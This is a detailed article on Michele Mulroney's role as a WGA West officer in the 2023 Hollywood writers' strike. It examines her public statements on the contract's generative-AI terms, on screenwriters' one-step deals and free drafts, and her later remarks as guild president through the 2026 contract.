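# Michele Mulroney and the 2023 Writers' Strike: Office, Public Statements and the AI Terms

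## The guild, the studios and the vice president's office

Michele Mulroney is a screenwriter who served as vice president of the Writers Guild of America West (WGA West), the Los Angeles-based union of film and television writers, from 2021 to 2025. On 2 May 2023, the union and its eastern counterpart began a 148-day strike against the Hollywood studios and streaming companies. The resulting contract restricted how those companies may use artificial intelligence in screenwriting, and Mulroney was among the union leaders who spoke publicly on the subject. Mulroney became president of WGA West in 2025, and news coverage of that election called the former vice president "a key negotiator" of 2023. That description is hard to judge without knowing what a vice president of this union does, who else represented the writers in the negotiations and which of them did the talking.

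### The unions, the companies and the contract

WGA West and the Writers Guild of America East (WGA East) are separate unions with their own officers, governed by a board in the west and a council in the east. They bargain jointly for the national film and television contract. That contract covered about 11,500 writers in 2023, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

The employers bargain as a group too, through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). The companies it represented in 2023 included Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, NBCUniversal, Paramount and Sony, as well as Netflix, Amazon and Apple, technology companies that had moved into film and television.

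The two sides negotiate the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), usually a three-year contract. Companies under the agreement may not pay writers less than its minimums, but a writer in demand can negotiate more. The MBA in force when the dispute began dated from 2020 and expired at midnight on 1 May 2023.

The guild's proposal on artificial intelligence depended on two of the contract's terms. "Literary material" is the writing that the contract covers, such as treatments, scripts and rewrites. Writers Guild of America West's *Constitution and Bylaws* counts several kinds of this writing toward membership, giving a writer 24 units for a feature screenplay, 12 for a rewrite of one and 6 for a polish. "Source material" is existing work, such as a novel, that a writer adapts into a script, and its presence affects the writer's pay, credit and rights.

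Residuals are payments to writers when their work runs again or stays available after its first release. Streaming had disrupted these payments, because a series that stays permanently in a catalog has no reruns in the traditional sense. Lisa Takeuchi Cullen, a WGA East vice president, recalled in Rutgers University's *Behind the Scenes of the Writers Strike* that actors from the Netflix series *Orange Is the New Black* had posted photographs of their residual checks for two or three cents. Writers had the same complaint about the formula.

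### From the strike vote to the walkout

The guild's leaders cannot call a strike on their own. Under the constitution, a negotiating committee of writers drafts demands, which the governing bodies of both unions and then the members must approve. The committee bargains until it is ready to recommend either ratifying a deal or ending the talks and issuing a "restraining order", the constitution's term for an instruction to members to stop working for the companies. The governing bodies vote on that recommendation, and a strike also needs the members' approval.

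Members authorized a strike in a vote held from 11 to 17 April 2023, while talks were under way. The Writers Guild of America's *Strike Authorization Vote Results* (2023) put the count at 9,020 to 198, or 97.85 percent in favor. Turnout was 78.79 percent of eligible members across the two unions, and both percentages were records for the guild. The vote allowed the leaders to call a strike if the contract ran out without a deal, and it showed the companies how much support a strike would have.

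Committee co-chair Chris Keyser later said that in a similar vote in 2017, the leadership had overemphasized the idea that a large yes vote would prevent a strike. In 2023, the leaders told members to vote yes only if they accepted that a strike might follow. The 97.85 percent yes vote is therefore a better measure of members' willingness to stop work than such votes often are.

Six weeks of talks produced no agreement. On 1 May, the negotiating committee unanimously rejected the AMPTP's last offer and recommended a strike, according to the Writers Guild of America's announcement to members, *WGA on Strike* (2023). The WGA West board and the WGA East council then voted unanimously to call one, and it began at 12:01 a.m. Pacific time on 2 May. Mulroney belonged to both the committee and the board. The announcement lists her among the committee's signatories but does not give individual votes.

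### What the vice president may do

Mulroney held those two seats because of her office. The WGA West board consists of sixteen elected members and three officers: the president, the vice president and the secretary-treasurer. Officers vote on everything that comes before the board, and their office also makes them members of every committee in the union.

Beyond that, the office has few formal powers. The vice president exercises the president's powers when the president is absent, takes over if the presidency becomes permanently vacant, and performs other duties the board assigns. The president is the chief executive officer, chairs the meetings, acts as a spokesperson and represents the union to other organizations. No clause gives the vice president a bargaining role apart from the committee seat, or a right to speak for the union while the president is available.

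Mulroney's interviews during the strike therefore probably rested on assignment or custom. In a conversation with Keyser after the strike, John August, a screenwriter on the negotiating committee and host of the podcast *Scriptnotes*, said that staff gave board and committee members talking points. They could generally repeat what the guild had already emailed its members, but were not supposed to go much beyond it, especially with the media. A vice president quoted in the press was in most cases giving an agreed position, not necessarily a personal view.

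### Who ran the talks

The constitution provides for a negotiating committee of 17, but Writers Guild of America West's *WGA Announces 2023 MBA Negotiating Committee* lists 24 appointed writers and six *ex officio* members, three officers from each union. The six included Mulroney, Cullen and Meredith Stiehm, the WGA West president.

Keyser and David A. Goodman, both television writers and former presidents of WGA West, chaired the committee. Keyser also wrote and delivered the speeches that set out the guild's case to its members. The first speech went through 22 drafts, with notes from the board, the committee and the staff, and Keyser compared the process to a 40-person writers' room. Mulroney may well have contributed notes, as most of those involved did, but Keyser and August do not single out any by her.

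The guild's chief negotiator was a member of staff. The guild first gave the job to David Young, the executive director of WGA West, who had led every round of talks with the AMPTP since 2007, the year of the previous writers' strike. Bargaining was due to open on 20 March 2023. On 28 February, the guild told members that Young was going on medical leave and that Ellen Stutzman, the assistant executive director, would take over, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WGA chief negotiator David Young replaced due to illness* (2023). TheWrap's *WGA Exec Director David Young Goes on Medical Leave* reported that Stutzman had joined the guild 17 years earlier as a researcher and had played a key role in the three previous rounds of bargaining.

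Stutzman kept the job to the end. In August the AMPTP asked for a private meeting about restarting talks, and Stutzman attended with one colleague, Tony Segall. In November Young left the union when his contract ended, and Stutzman succeeded him as executive director.

### Mulroney's record in the guild

Mulroney came to the 2023 talks with more bargaining experience than the *ex officio* listing suggests. A WGA West member since 2004, she had worked mainly in feature films, co-writing *Sherlock Holmes: A Game of Shadows* (2011) and *Power Rangers* (2017). Feature writers have their own grievances, including "one-step" deals, which guarantee payment for only one draft. Many writers on these deals find that the producer wants more rewriting before giving the script to the studio and releasing the money. To remedy this, screenwriters sought a guaranteed "second step", a further draft for which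 the company must pay.

Before becoming an officer, Mulroney co-chaired a WGA West subcommittee with August. *To My Fellow WGA West Members*, August's open letter from the union's 2019 election, lists the subcommittee's three concerns as free work, one-step deals and late payment. The subcommittee's members met the heads of Paramount, Sony, Warner Bros., Universal and Disney and ran a campaign against unpaid writing. August gave Mulroney "the lion's share of the credit" for the results. The letter endorsed candidates, so some generosity is to be expected, but August could have claimed that credit himself.

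Mulroney beat two opponents that year to become secretary-treasurer. Writers Guild of America East's *Negotiating Committee* lists Mulroney, Shawn Ryan and Betsy Thomas as co-chairs for the next MBA talks, in 2020. Young was chief negotiator. August recalled that the committee had planned to take on streaming pay until the pandemic made a strike threat impossible. It did win paid family leave. Mulroney therefore had a larger formal role in bargaining in 2020 than in 2023, when Goodman and Keyser were co-chairs.

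Mulroney won the vice presidency in 2021, when all three officers ran unopposed, and the presidency in 2025, also unopposed. The table gives the vote counts from the union's four announcements: Writers Guild of America West (2019), Writers Guild of America West's *WGAW Announces 2021 Officers and Board of Directors Election Results* (2021), Writers Guild of America West (2023) and Writers Guild of America West (2025).

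| Year | Office | Votes for Mulroney | Votes for opponents | Valid ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Secretary-treasurer | 4,164 | 1,459 (two candidates) | 5,809 |
| 2021 | Vice president | 2,686 | Unopposed | 2,975 |
| 2023 | Vice president | 3,235 | 411 | 3,783 |
| 2025 | President | 2,241 | Unopposed | 2,567 |

Term limits partly explain the move from one office to the next. Officers serve two-year terms and may not hold the same post for three terms in a row, so by 2025 neither Stiehm nor Mulroney could run again for the office she held.

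### An election in the middle of a strike

The 2023 election fell during the strike. Members voted from 29 August to 19 September, and the result came one day before the talks that produced a deal, according to TheWrap's *Meredith Stiehm Easily Reelected as WGA West President* (2023). Members had gone about twenty weeks without studio work and still had no contract, and the election gave anyone who blamed the leadership a chance to vote against it.

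Mulroney took 3,235 votes to 411 for Isaac Gómez, or 89 percent of the votes cast for the two candidates. The other officers did about as well, Stiehm with 3,354 votes and Thomas with 3,182, and all five incumbents who stood for the board kept their seats. Because the totals were so close together, members were most likely endorsing the leadership as a group. It is impossible to tell from the count how much of Mulroney's support was personal, let alone what voters thought of her position on artificial intelligence.

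Turnout further limits what the result shows about Mulroney's support. The announcement does not give the number of eligible voters, but in 2019 it was 9,988. If the electorate was about the same size in 2023, some 38 percent of members voted, and roughly a third of the membership voted for Mulroney. That turnout is higher than in 2021, when no officer post was contested. It is well below the 58 percent of 2019, when the guild was in another bitter dispute, with the talent agencies, and a challenger to the president drew 1,282 votes. It is also half the turnout in the two unions' strike vote in April.

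Keyser remarked that members who trust the leadership often do not bother to come to guild meetings. The same may be true of its elections, so low turnout does not necessarily show discontent. Organized opposition to Mulroney and the other officers was very small at a point when it might have been large, but it is a guess that the majority who did not vote had confidence in them.

### "A key negotiator"

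The description comes from a short news item, TheWrap's *WGA West Names Officers, Board Members After 2025 Elections* (2025), which gives no support for it. Two years earlier, TheWrap's *WGA's Chris Keyser and David Goodman* had described the two co-chairs in similar words, as the guild's "top negotiators".

Accounts written at the time fit the earlier label better. The Los Angeles Times' *False starts, secret talks* (2023), a long reconstruction of how the strike ended, traces the breakthrough to Keyser's September phone calls to the chief executives of Disney and Warner Bros. Discovery. It quotes Keyser, Goodman and Stiehm but does not mention Mulroney. After the strike, the guild released four closing videos by Goodman, Keyser, Stiehm and Stutzman, which are listed in the Writers Guild of America's *Updates* (2023).

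The best evidence on the other side is TheWrap's *5 Days to End the Strike*, for which Mulroney described the final talks as a direct participant. Even there, she credited Keyser's calls with preparing the way for the deal and Stutzman with completing it. Her account deserves slightly less weight because some showrunners had been claiming that Young was secretly directing the talks while on leave. Mulroney flatly denied this, and she had good reason to emphasize Stutzman's role and no reason to promote her own.

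Committee members who did not make the calls also mattered. During the last week the committee met the companies in the main conference room and decided in side rooms what to press and what to give up. Adam Conover, another member, told TheWrap that when the television writers saw they would not win guaranteed pay through postproduction, they chose to use their remaining leverage for screenwriters and for writers of comedy-variety, talk and game shows. Screenwriters got their second step, which Mulroney's subcommittee had worked toward years before. Conover described a collective choice and named nobody, and no published account identifies who argued for what, so it is unclear whether she influenced the result.

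Calling Mulroney "a negotiator" is accurate because she sat on the body that bargained. Calling her a "key" one goes beyond the evidence, although outsiders can't rule it out because the side-room talks were private. Another article from the 2025 election, TheWrap's *Michele Mulroney to Become Next WGA West President After Running Unopposed*, makes the more defensible claim that Stiehm and Mulroney led the union through the strike alongside the leaders of WGA East. That describes elected office, which came with a vote on the board that called the strike.

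## How artificial intelligence became a central demand

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The guild was due to open talks with the AMPTP less than four months later, and its leaders were focused on minimum pay, residuals and the number of writers on a television show. Few of them expected to bargain over generative AI, software like ChatGPT that produces text or other content from patterns learned from existing work.

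### The working group and the first proposal

Accounts differ on when the guild took up AI. According to Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024), a think-tank study based on interviews with writers, generative AI was not among the leaders' priorities at the end of 2022. Goodman, the negotiating committee's co-chair, told Brookings that they recognized its importance in late winter and early spring. But in a blog post of 19 May 2023, August dated the first suggestion of an AI demand to November 2022. Both accounts can be right if a few members raised the subject early and the leadership recognized its importance months later. August remembered having to explain to the committee why AI belonged on the agenda at all, when it was "a tiny little footnote at the end".

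The early advocates included a small AI working group, which John Lopez, a writer and producer with friends in the AI industry, described to the newsletter Disconnect (2023). When ChatGPT came out, Lopez emailed friends on the board to ask whether anyone was working on the issue, and the guild put Lopez on an existing committee. Its other members included August, Deric Hughes, Dan Robichaud and John Rogers, a writer who had trained as a physicist. They experimented with ChatGPT and its rivals Bard and Claude, swapped links about new releases, and then briefed senior leaders on what they had learned in a long call. Keyser later thanked Lopez on a picket line for alerting the leadership.

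Lopez does not mention Mulroney, though he lists only some of the group's members. She may have been on the leaders' call, but no published account places her in the group or credits her with the proposal.

In February 2023 the guild included the regulation of AI material in its "Pattern of Demands", the list of aims it draws up before bargaining (Newser, *Writers Guild Would Allow AI in Scriptwriting*). Its negotiators discussed a proposal with the companies at the first session, on 20 March. According to Geisinger (2023), *Writers Guild of America proposal to allow AI in script writing*, the guild explained the proposal on Twitter two days later, surprising people who had expected a ban. Under the proposal, writers could use a chatbot as a tool, and a studio could show a writer AI-generated text as it might show them a Wikipedia article. That text could not count as source material or affect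 the writing credits.

The WGA thread said that companies could not assign writers AI-generated material to adapt, but the trade paper Variety reported that an executive could give a writer an AI-generated script to rewrite. The guild was probably using "assign" in its contractual sense. "Assigned material" is writing that a company gives a writer to work from, and it can lower the writer's fee. On that reading, a studio could give a writer an AI draft but could not pay the writer less because of it.

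### The price of a rewrite

A studio could ask a chatbot for a heist film set in Beijing, get a rough script and hire a writer only to rewrite it. The WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2021) lists the lowest fees a company could pay in the last year before the strike. The table shows the fees for a film costing $5 million or more. A treatment is a prose outline of the story.

| Work | Minimum fee | Rewrite fee as a share of it |
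|---|---|---|
| Rewrite of a screenplay | $40,622 | |
| Screenplay based on existing material, without treatment | $91,382 | 44% |
| Original screenplay, without treatment | $111,694 | 36% |
| Original screenplay, with treatment | $152,461 | 27% |

The writer would receive $40,622 if the chatbot's script counted as a first draft, but at least $111,694 if it didn't, because the writer would then be the author of an original screenplay. The lower fee would not necessarily mean less work. Lopez said that rewriting a really bad script can be harder than starting from a blank page, and that screenwriters hired for a rewrite often start again from page one.

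The draft could also reduce what the writer earned later. If it counted as source material, the writer's credit might change from "written by" to "screenplay by". Geisinger said the first earned 100 percent of residuals and the second 75 percent. The guild's rate for showing a cinema film on television or streaming services was 1.2 percent of the distributor's receipts. On receipts of $10 million, full residuals would be $120,000 and the reduced share $90,000. A rewriter who received no credit would get no residuals. The writer might also lose "separated rights", which the contract reserves for writers of original material and which include some rights in sequels.

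This was a fear about what studios might do, and it is unclear whether the old contract would have allowed it. Since the strike, the guild has met with every major studio about AI. Its magazine, Written By, reported that the guild had found no evidence that the studios were using AI to generate written material. The fear may still have been justified, because the 2023 contract removed most of what studios would have saved by doing so.

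### The positions on 1 May

By the contract's last day, the guild had proposed that AI could not write or rewrite literary material, that AI output could not serve as source material, and that nobody could use scripts covered by the MBA to train AI. The first two terms dealt with the rewrite problem and the third with imitation. August called imitation the "Nora Ephron Problem," since a company could feed Ephron's screenplays into a system and ask for a new script in her voice.

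The AMPTP rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology. Both positions appear in a two-page status sheet that the WGA (2023) published when the strike began. AI is the last open item on the sheet, which mostly covers pay, staffing and residuals. The guild wanted at least six writers in rooms that work before a series is approved, and an extra residual for programs with large audiences. It valued its proposals at about $429 million a year and the companies' offer at about $86 million.

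On paper, the companies were less dismissive of AI than of many other proposals. The sheet lists seven, including those on staff size and audience-based residuals, that they rejected without a counteroffer.

The companies gave their reasons three days later in the AMPTP's *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023). They said that AI raised difficult creative and legal questions that needed much more discussion. Writers, they said, wanted to use the technology without changing how credits were decided, which was complicated because AI material could not be copyrighted. The AMPTP also pointed out that the contract already defined a writer as a person, so a chatbot could not receive a credit. The companies preferred to leave the subject until 2026, when the next contract would be due. According to Brookings, they were within their rights, because federal labor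 law treats adopting technology as a management decision that employers need not bargain over.

The AMPTP's statement was correct about the definition of a writer but did not address writers' main worry, which was being paid only a rewrite fee for repairing a chatbot's work. They were less worried about a chatbot receiving screen credit.

Annual meetings would also have left the guild without contract language for three years. Keyser told August that when the guild waited too long to raise an issue, the companies would say that the contract on that point was "mature" and writers had accepted it for years. Lopez feared that by 2026 the studios would have established their own practices and the guild would have to bargain against them.

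### From footnote to rallying cry

August and Keyser thought the companies had made AI a bigger issue by refusing to bargain over it, which Keyser called "a huge mistake on the companies' part". Leaders could tell members that the studios would not even discuss AI, and members took this as a sign that the studios had plans for it. Goodman similarly says the leadership had thought of AI as a future risk until the rejection made it seem immediate. All three were on the winning side and might be expected to blame the companies, but Brookings reports that several studio executives later acknowledged the mistake.

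The refusal cannot be the whole explanation, because the companies had rejected many other proposals more bluntly without the same effect. AI was also unusually easy to understand. Anyone could try ChatGPT at home, and many writers had. In the first week of the strike, *A.I. is one of the main reasons that Hollywood writers are on* (Coyle, 2023) reported picket signs reading "ChatGPT doesn't have childhood trauma" and "I heard AI refuses to take notes". Lopez began to see such signs within a few weeks of the walkout and was pleasantly surprised.

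The guild had lacked a slogan. Its agenda covered screenwriters, television staff and comedy-variety writers, and early on members kept asking Keyser what the "bumper sticker" was. August said the closest the guild came was "Put money back in writers' pockets and power back in writers' hands". AI gave the guild a simpler story that tied the other demands together and strengthened the argument over staffing and pay. Writers already believed that studios wanted fewer people in the writers' room for fewer weeks, and Keyser said that with AI this might end with "very few writers and a machine".

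People outside the guild recognized the threat too. August, who gave many of the guild's interviews on AI, recalled reporters who stopped recording to say that the same thing was happening in their own industry. The directors' union reached a deal with the AMPTP in early June, and August said that its weak AI terms angered writers and drew more attention to the issue. Actors went on strike in July, also with AI demands. Dalton (2023) wrote in *Writers strike* that AI had by then "surged to the forefront" of Hollywood's labor disputes, alongside the older arguments over pay. When the writers' strike ended, Biden (2023) mentioned the deal's "assurances related to artificial intelligence" in *Statement from President Joe Biden on Tentative Agreement*.

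AI had become the strike's most visible issue, but it was one of many in the negotiations. In late August the guild listed six areas in which the companies' latest proposals fell short. AI was one of them, and the other five concerned pay, staffing, residuals and benefits.

### The case against the demand

Some supporters of the strike thought the guild was wrong about AI. Techdirt's *The Writers’ Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not* endorsed the pay demands but compared the AI proposal to banning airplanes because people like road trips. Its writer, who had done such work, said ChatGPT could produce a synopsis, a character list and a treatment in three minutes instead of weeks or months, so writers could spend their time on the scenes. The article also cited the British print unions that struck in 1986 against desktop computers and lost, and argued that if AI could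 do a job better, the job should go.

The article ended by complaining that the union would not let writers use the tool. This was wrong, though the blunt wording of the 1 May summary made this an easy mistake. The guild had said in March that writers could use AI, and Michael Winship, the president of WGA East, told Coyle in the first week of the strike that "we're not totally against AI". The dispute was over who controlled its use and who kept the savings.

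Haskell (2023), in *Striking writers explain why they must address AI 'plagiarism machines' now*, reported that writers did not expect AI to replace their creativity but feared that executives would use it to replace their jobs. The screenwriter Jonterri Gadson told Coyle that writers did not want to become "gig workers, just revising what AI does". Lopez argued that if a studio has to pay the same fee with or without an AI draft, it has no reason to choose a worse draft because it is cheaper, but it can still use AI where the result is better.

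Lopez also thought that the chatbots wrote badly and would improve more slowly than people expected. That judgment, based on the systems of 2023, has not held up well. The argument about fees does not depend on it, and arguably matters more as the drafts improve, because studios then have more reason to use them. Techdirt's strongest point also still holds: a union can protect the price of its members' work, but equal fees do not guarantee that studios will keep hiring as many writers. In the article's comments, its writer suggested giving writers a percentage of every film they work on, which accepts the guild's premise that they should share in the gains.

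### The August offer

The companies made their first counteroffer of the strike on 11 August, after 102 days. It contained detailed AI terms, which the AMPTP (2023) published on 22 August. The companies confirmed that generative AI was not a writer and that its output was not literary material. A company that gave a writer unpublished AI material would have to disclose that AI had produced it. The material would not lower the writer's fee, affect their credit or disqualify them from separated rights. The companies also accepted the guild's proposal that they could not require a writer to use AI.

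Under these terms, the writer of the Beijing heist film would receive the $111,694 fee for an original screenplay, before any general pay rise, rather than the $40,622 fee for a rewrite. The AMPTP noted that this was better than a writer would get for reworking a script bought from a British writer outside the MBA. The AMPTP had moved a long way from its offer of annual meetings and conceded most of what the guild had sought on pay and credit.

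The guild's demands had grown in the meantime. August said that the original proposals had not required companies to tell writers when material came from AI. The companies had refused to bargain in the spring, and Keyser thought that the months of delay had produced a much more sophisticated set of proposals.

The WGA's *Negotiations Update 8-24-23* (2023) acknowledged "real discussions" and movement on AI but told members the offer was not yet sufficient. Its one example was that the companies still refused to regulate the use of writers' work to train AI systems to write new material.

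Training AI on scripts was a harder issue to settle than fees because the studios generally own the copyright in the scripts they commission. Keyser said he had not understood this problem before the strike. An outside AI company that copied the scripts might be infringing the studios' rights as well as harming writers, but a studio training a system on its own library was using its own property. Lopez believed studios should still need writers' consent and have to pay them, since buying one script should not give a studio the right to reproduce a writer's voice.

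The two sides also disagreed about who was holding up the talks. In a September statement, the AMPTP (2023) said the guild had detailed a revised AI proposal on 16 August and the companies had answered the next day. It described the parties as close on AI and said the guild had not responded when asked to identify "any remaining holes" in the offer. The guild may not have replied formally, but the companies almost certainly knew the main gap, because the guild's letter of 24 August had named AI training.

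### The last weeks of bargaining

While the talks were stalled, the guild took its case on AI to Washington. Stiehm, as president, appeared at a Senate forum on AI in September, according to the Writers Guild of America's strike bulletin of 21 September. The bulletin's summary does not mention Mulroney.

Formal bargaining had resumed the day before, with four studio chief executives attending, and the negotiators reached a tentative agreement on 24 September. According to Coyle (2023), in *Hollywood screenwriters' deal hints at future labor battles*, disagreement over the wording on AI helped prolong the final week, partly because the technology was changing so fast.

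Coyle does not say which clause caused the trouble. It was most likely the one on training AI, because the companies had largely conceded the points on fees and credit in August, and the two sides never agreed on training. Lopez said they had agreed to disagree, with the guild keeping its right to challenge the use of writers' work.

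## What Mulroney said in public

Mulroney's fullest surviving remarks on AI from the strike are four sentences in *WGA is prepared for ‘deep strike’ if necessary, says guild VP* (2023), published by the Los Angeles public radio station KCRW in mid-May, as the strike entered its third week. Mulroney said the guild wanted protection for its members and did not want AI to replace writers "in fundamental ways", but was not telling studios that AI "can't be part of your process." She said replacing writers would be bad for creativity and for the studios' own business.

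### The business argument

Mulroney gave KCRW no direct evidence that replacing writers would hurt the business. She came closest when responding to the studios' complaint that they were earning less than before and could not pay writers as the older business models had. She replied that more content than ever was being made and that writers were still creating characters audiences loved. She said both sides would therefore gain from keeping "the system that has worked for so long" as intact as possible. The guild's own rebuttal was that its demands would cost each studio less than 1 percent of annual revenue.

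A studio could accept all of this and still disagree about AI. Past hits show that human writers can produce hits, but they don't show that a writer starting from a chatbot's draft would do worse. More content also doesn't necessarily mean more profit. A studio might add that if replacing writers hurt its business, it would notice and stop without a contract clause requiring it to.

That last objection is weaker than it looks, because the damage could take years to appear. August made a similar point to the screenwriter Cole Haddon in *A Matter of Survival*, an article in Haddon's newsletter. August said that writers who leave a project after one draft do not learn how to turn a script into a film, and that studios will eventually run short of people who can. The same shortage could occur if AI took over early drafts, and each studio would be tempted to let its competitors pay to train writers.

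Two other arguments would have helped Mulroney, though neither appears in KCRW's article. The AMPTP had said on 4 May that AI material could not be copyrighted, which is a serious drawback for companies that make money by owning films. Paying a writer the minimum fee for a rewrite instead of an original screenplay would also have saved only about $71,000, or 1.4 percent of a $5 million budget. The saving would be larger with better-paid writers, and studios also pay for many scripts they never film, but a bad script can ruin a much larger investment.

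Mulroney's point about the amount of content was soon out of date. By autumn 2025, she was blaming the companies for a "drastic pullback in production and employment".

### Was the wording consistent with the proposal?

In its formal proposal, the guild sounded much less accommodating. It proposed to ban using AI to write or rewrite scripts, using AI output as source material, and training AI on writers' work.

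On the first two points, Mulroney's account was broadly fair. The guild had already said in March that it would accept AI as a tool if pay and credit were unaffected, and a studio's "process" includes work the proposal did not touch, such as budgeting and scheduling. But "in fundamental ways" was looser than anything in the proposal, and Mulroney did not say which uses she considered fundamental. An executive might have taken the phrase to mean that a machine could do a light polish, whereas the guild's ban on AI rewriting had no exception for small jobs.

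The proposal's ban on training is harder to reconcile with what Mulroney said. It would have stopped a studio from using its own library to build a scriptwriting system. KCRW quotes nothing from her on the subject, so listeners heard a milder version of the guild's position, without the demand that later proved hardest to settle.

The mild tone was probably the guild's choice as much as Mulroney's, since Winship had taken the same position with Coyle and board members used shared talking points. It was also a reasonable guide to what the guild would accept, since the final contract, as Brookings describes it, lets writers decide whether and how to use generative AI as a tool. Mulroney was less flexible about the strike itself, which she called a last resort but sometimes necessary.

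### Unpaid drafts and the second step

Mulroney said much more about screenwriters' working conditions. On 17 May she and Goodman were the guests on *Your WGA Strike Questions Answered By Negotiating Committee Members* (2023), a 45-minute episode of The Screenwriting Life, a podcast hosted by Meg LeFauve and Lorien McKenna. According to the published summary, they explained what writers were fighting for, why the stakes were so high and how listeners could help. The summary does not quote either guest or mention AI, so it does not show what Mulroney said about AI.

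Her emailed answers to Haddon about one-step deals are the most detailed statement of her views from the strike. Mulroney said that studio lawyers began introducing these deals about a decade earlier and presented them as good for everyone. A studio could try an unproven writer, or an idea that might not work as a film, without committing much money, and writers would get chances they might otherwise have missed. But the deals went from the exception to the standard, she said, and for writers they became "gateways to endless free drafts".

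Producers can extract these drafts because part of the fee is due only on delivery, and the writer knows the company doesn't have to order another draft. Dante Harper, a screenwriter on the WGA West board, told Haddon about a recent one-step deal that took seven drafts to deliver, six of them unpaid.

Haddon also described a writer he called Will Appelbaum, who had a life-threatening medical condition. Appelbaum had until 31 March to earn enough to qualify for another period of union health insurance, and in January he delivered a screenplay that would have brought in the money. The studio asked for a free revision before it would accept the script, then for more changes, and accepted it only in the last days of March. Appelbaum estimated that a lapse in coverage would have cost $300,000.

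Mulroney told Haddon that it was "all too common" for members to lose health coverage while waiting for a delivery payment. She said that producers and executives had begun telling writers who refused further free work that they were not team players, and that agents were often unwilling to step in. New writers were especially afraid of getting a reputation for being difficult.

The guild's remedy was the guaranteed second step. Mulroney said that in the negotiations, an AMPTP representative described one studio's view of mandatory two-step deals as "toxic". By her account, the companies wanted to decide how long to employ a writer and did not want to be stuck with one who was not delivering. That account is plausible, and a studio that stops after one disappointing draft would lose that option under the guild's plan.

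Mulroney answered that nobody gets a screenplay right in one draft, and compared one-step deals to giving an actor a single take or a director a single cut. The comparison shows why scripts need revision, but not why the same writer should do it. She argued more convincingly that studios already get several drafts under these deals, but "they just get them for free". If that is the usual practice, a second step mostly makes studios pay for work they already receive.

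It would not end free work, since a producer could still demand unpaid changes before accepting either draft. The guild therefore also proposed that lower-paid screenwriters receive half their fee at the start and the rest in weekly installments, so that a company would have less money to withhold. Harper said this would cost the companies nothing, because they would owe the same total.

The guild had wanted a second step for screenwriters hired for less than 250 percent of the minimum fee. The companies at first rejected this and offered meetings to educate executives about free work, according to the WGA's comparison of its proposals with the results. The guild settled for 200 percent or less and extended the rule to screenplays that companies buy. For an original screenplay with a pre-strike minimum of $111,694, the proposal would have covered fees up to about $279,000, and the compromise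 covers fees up to about $223,000. The compromise protects the writers with the least bargaining power but leaves out some whom Mulroney had wanted to include.

### AI beside the screenwriters' demands

AI comes up in the interview only because Haddon raised it. Screenwriters had long complained that the guild neglected them in negotiations, and Haddon asked why 2023 would be different when issues such as AI were so prominent. Mulroney's published answer does not mention AI. "We are squarely in the features fight!" she wrote. She said that members who did different kinds of work were taking an interest in one another's problems, and that about half of feature writers also worked in television.

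She also called the 2020 agreement "yet another dismissive MBA from the AMPTP". Mulroney had co-chaired the guild's committee in those talks, so she was partly criticizing a contract she had helped negotiate.

In early May, the guild accused the companies of "stonewalling on free work for screenwriters and on AI for all writers", in a statement quoted by The Nation. Both disputes were about whether a company could get a finished script without paying the full price for the writing, so one article about screenwriters' pay does not show that Mulroney thought AI unimportant.

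Harper described an existing practice that closely resembled the feared use of AI. Companies were hiring screenwriters for a "rewrite" but telling them to ignore the earlier drafts and start again, for a fraction of the fee for a new script. A chatbot could make this even cheaper by supplying the draft to be ignored. Mulroney had worked on the issue of free work for years and was well placed to make that connection, but she did not make it in her published answers to Haddon or KCRW.

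### On the picket line

Few, if any, of Mulroney's remarks from the picket line seem to have survived. A photograph in the WGA strike bulletin *Solidarity Scores* (2023) shows her on the picket line at Fox Studios on 27 June with Keyser, Stiehm and leaders of the unions for professional football players and the US women's soccer team. The caption gives her name and office but doesn't quote her.

Screenwriters picketed Fox on 15 September, a more likely occasion for a speech by Mulroney. WGA's *Logging Steps for Two-Step Deals* (2023) reports a good turnout and lists guaranteed two-step deals among the picketers' aims. Mulroney had worked on that cause longest, but no comment by her from that day appears to be on record.

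The guild's list of press coverage also suggests that she was not one of its main public voices. From late July to early October, the WGA (2023) listed well over a hundred articles, and Mulroney's name does not appear in any of the headlines or summaries. Keyser and Winship both appear in entries about interviews marking the strike's hundredth day. Mulroney may have been quoted in the text of some articles.

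### AI after the strike

Mulroney discussed AI again in an interview with the Los Angeles Times soon after she became president in September 2025. By then, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had sued AI companies for copyright infringement. According to Wendy Lee, in *The Writers Guild helped bring Kimmel back*, Mulroney was glad to see some studios "come off the sidelines" and accused the AI companies of "stealing our members' work to build their models". She expected to be "wrangling that for the rest of our lives".

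The phrase about the sidelines was the guild's. *Written By* reports that the guild used the same words after the strike, when it confronted the heads of the major studios over their failure to act. The phrase therefore expressed an established union position, as Mulroney's remarks to KCRW probably did too.

In 2023 Mulroney criticized the studios and asked them not to replace writers. By 2025 she was condemning technology companies and welcoming the studios as late allies. She still appealed to an interest that writers and studios shared, first in good scripts and then in stopping unauthorized copying.

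That shared interest has limits, because the studios usually own the copyright. When Mulroney spoke of the studios protecting "their copyright" and of AI companies stealing "our members' work", she was referring to the same scripts. Damages from a lawsuit would go to the copyright owner, as would the fee if a studio licensed its films instead. In Lee's article, Mulroney does not say whether writers should receive a share of either.

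In December 2025 Disney, one of the companies that had sued, made a deal with OpenAI involving its video generator, Sora, and TheWrap reported objections from the entertainment unions. Two days before that report, The Ankler released *WGA Prez’ Dire Warning on Netflix-WB* (2025), a 31-minute podcast interview in which Mulroney spoke out about the sale of Warner Bros. and warned that a merger could reduce residuals. The interview's published summary does not mention AI.

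*'They're willing to fight.' WGA leaders brace for tough negotiations*, a Los Angeles Times article by Cerys Davies published in March before the 2026 contract talks, quotes August as saying that companies owe writers money if they use their work to generate AI output. The article quotes Mulroney on members' willingness to fight and her hope that the AMPTP had learned from 2023. They may simply have divided the topics between them, since August was co-chair of the negotiating committee and Mulroney again sat on it *ex officio*. There is no sign that she disagreed with August.

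Members ratified the new contract in April 2026. In the WGA (2026) announcement, Mulroney said the contract put the health fund back on a sustainable path and built on the gains of the strike. The announcement's mention of AI came from Tom Fontana, the president of WGA East, who said the unions would monitor developments in it.

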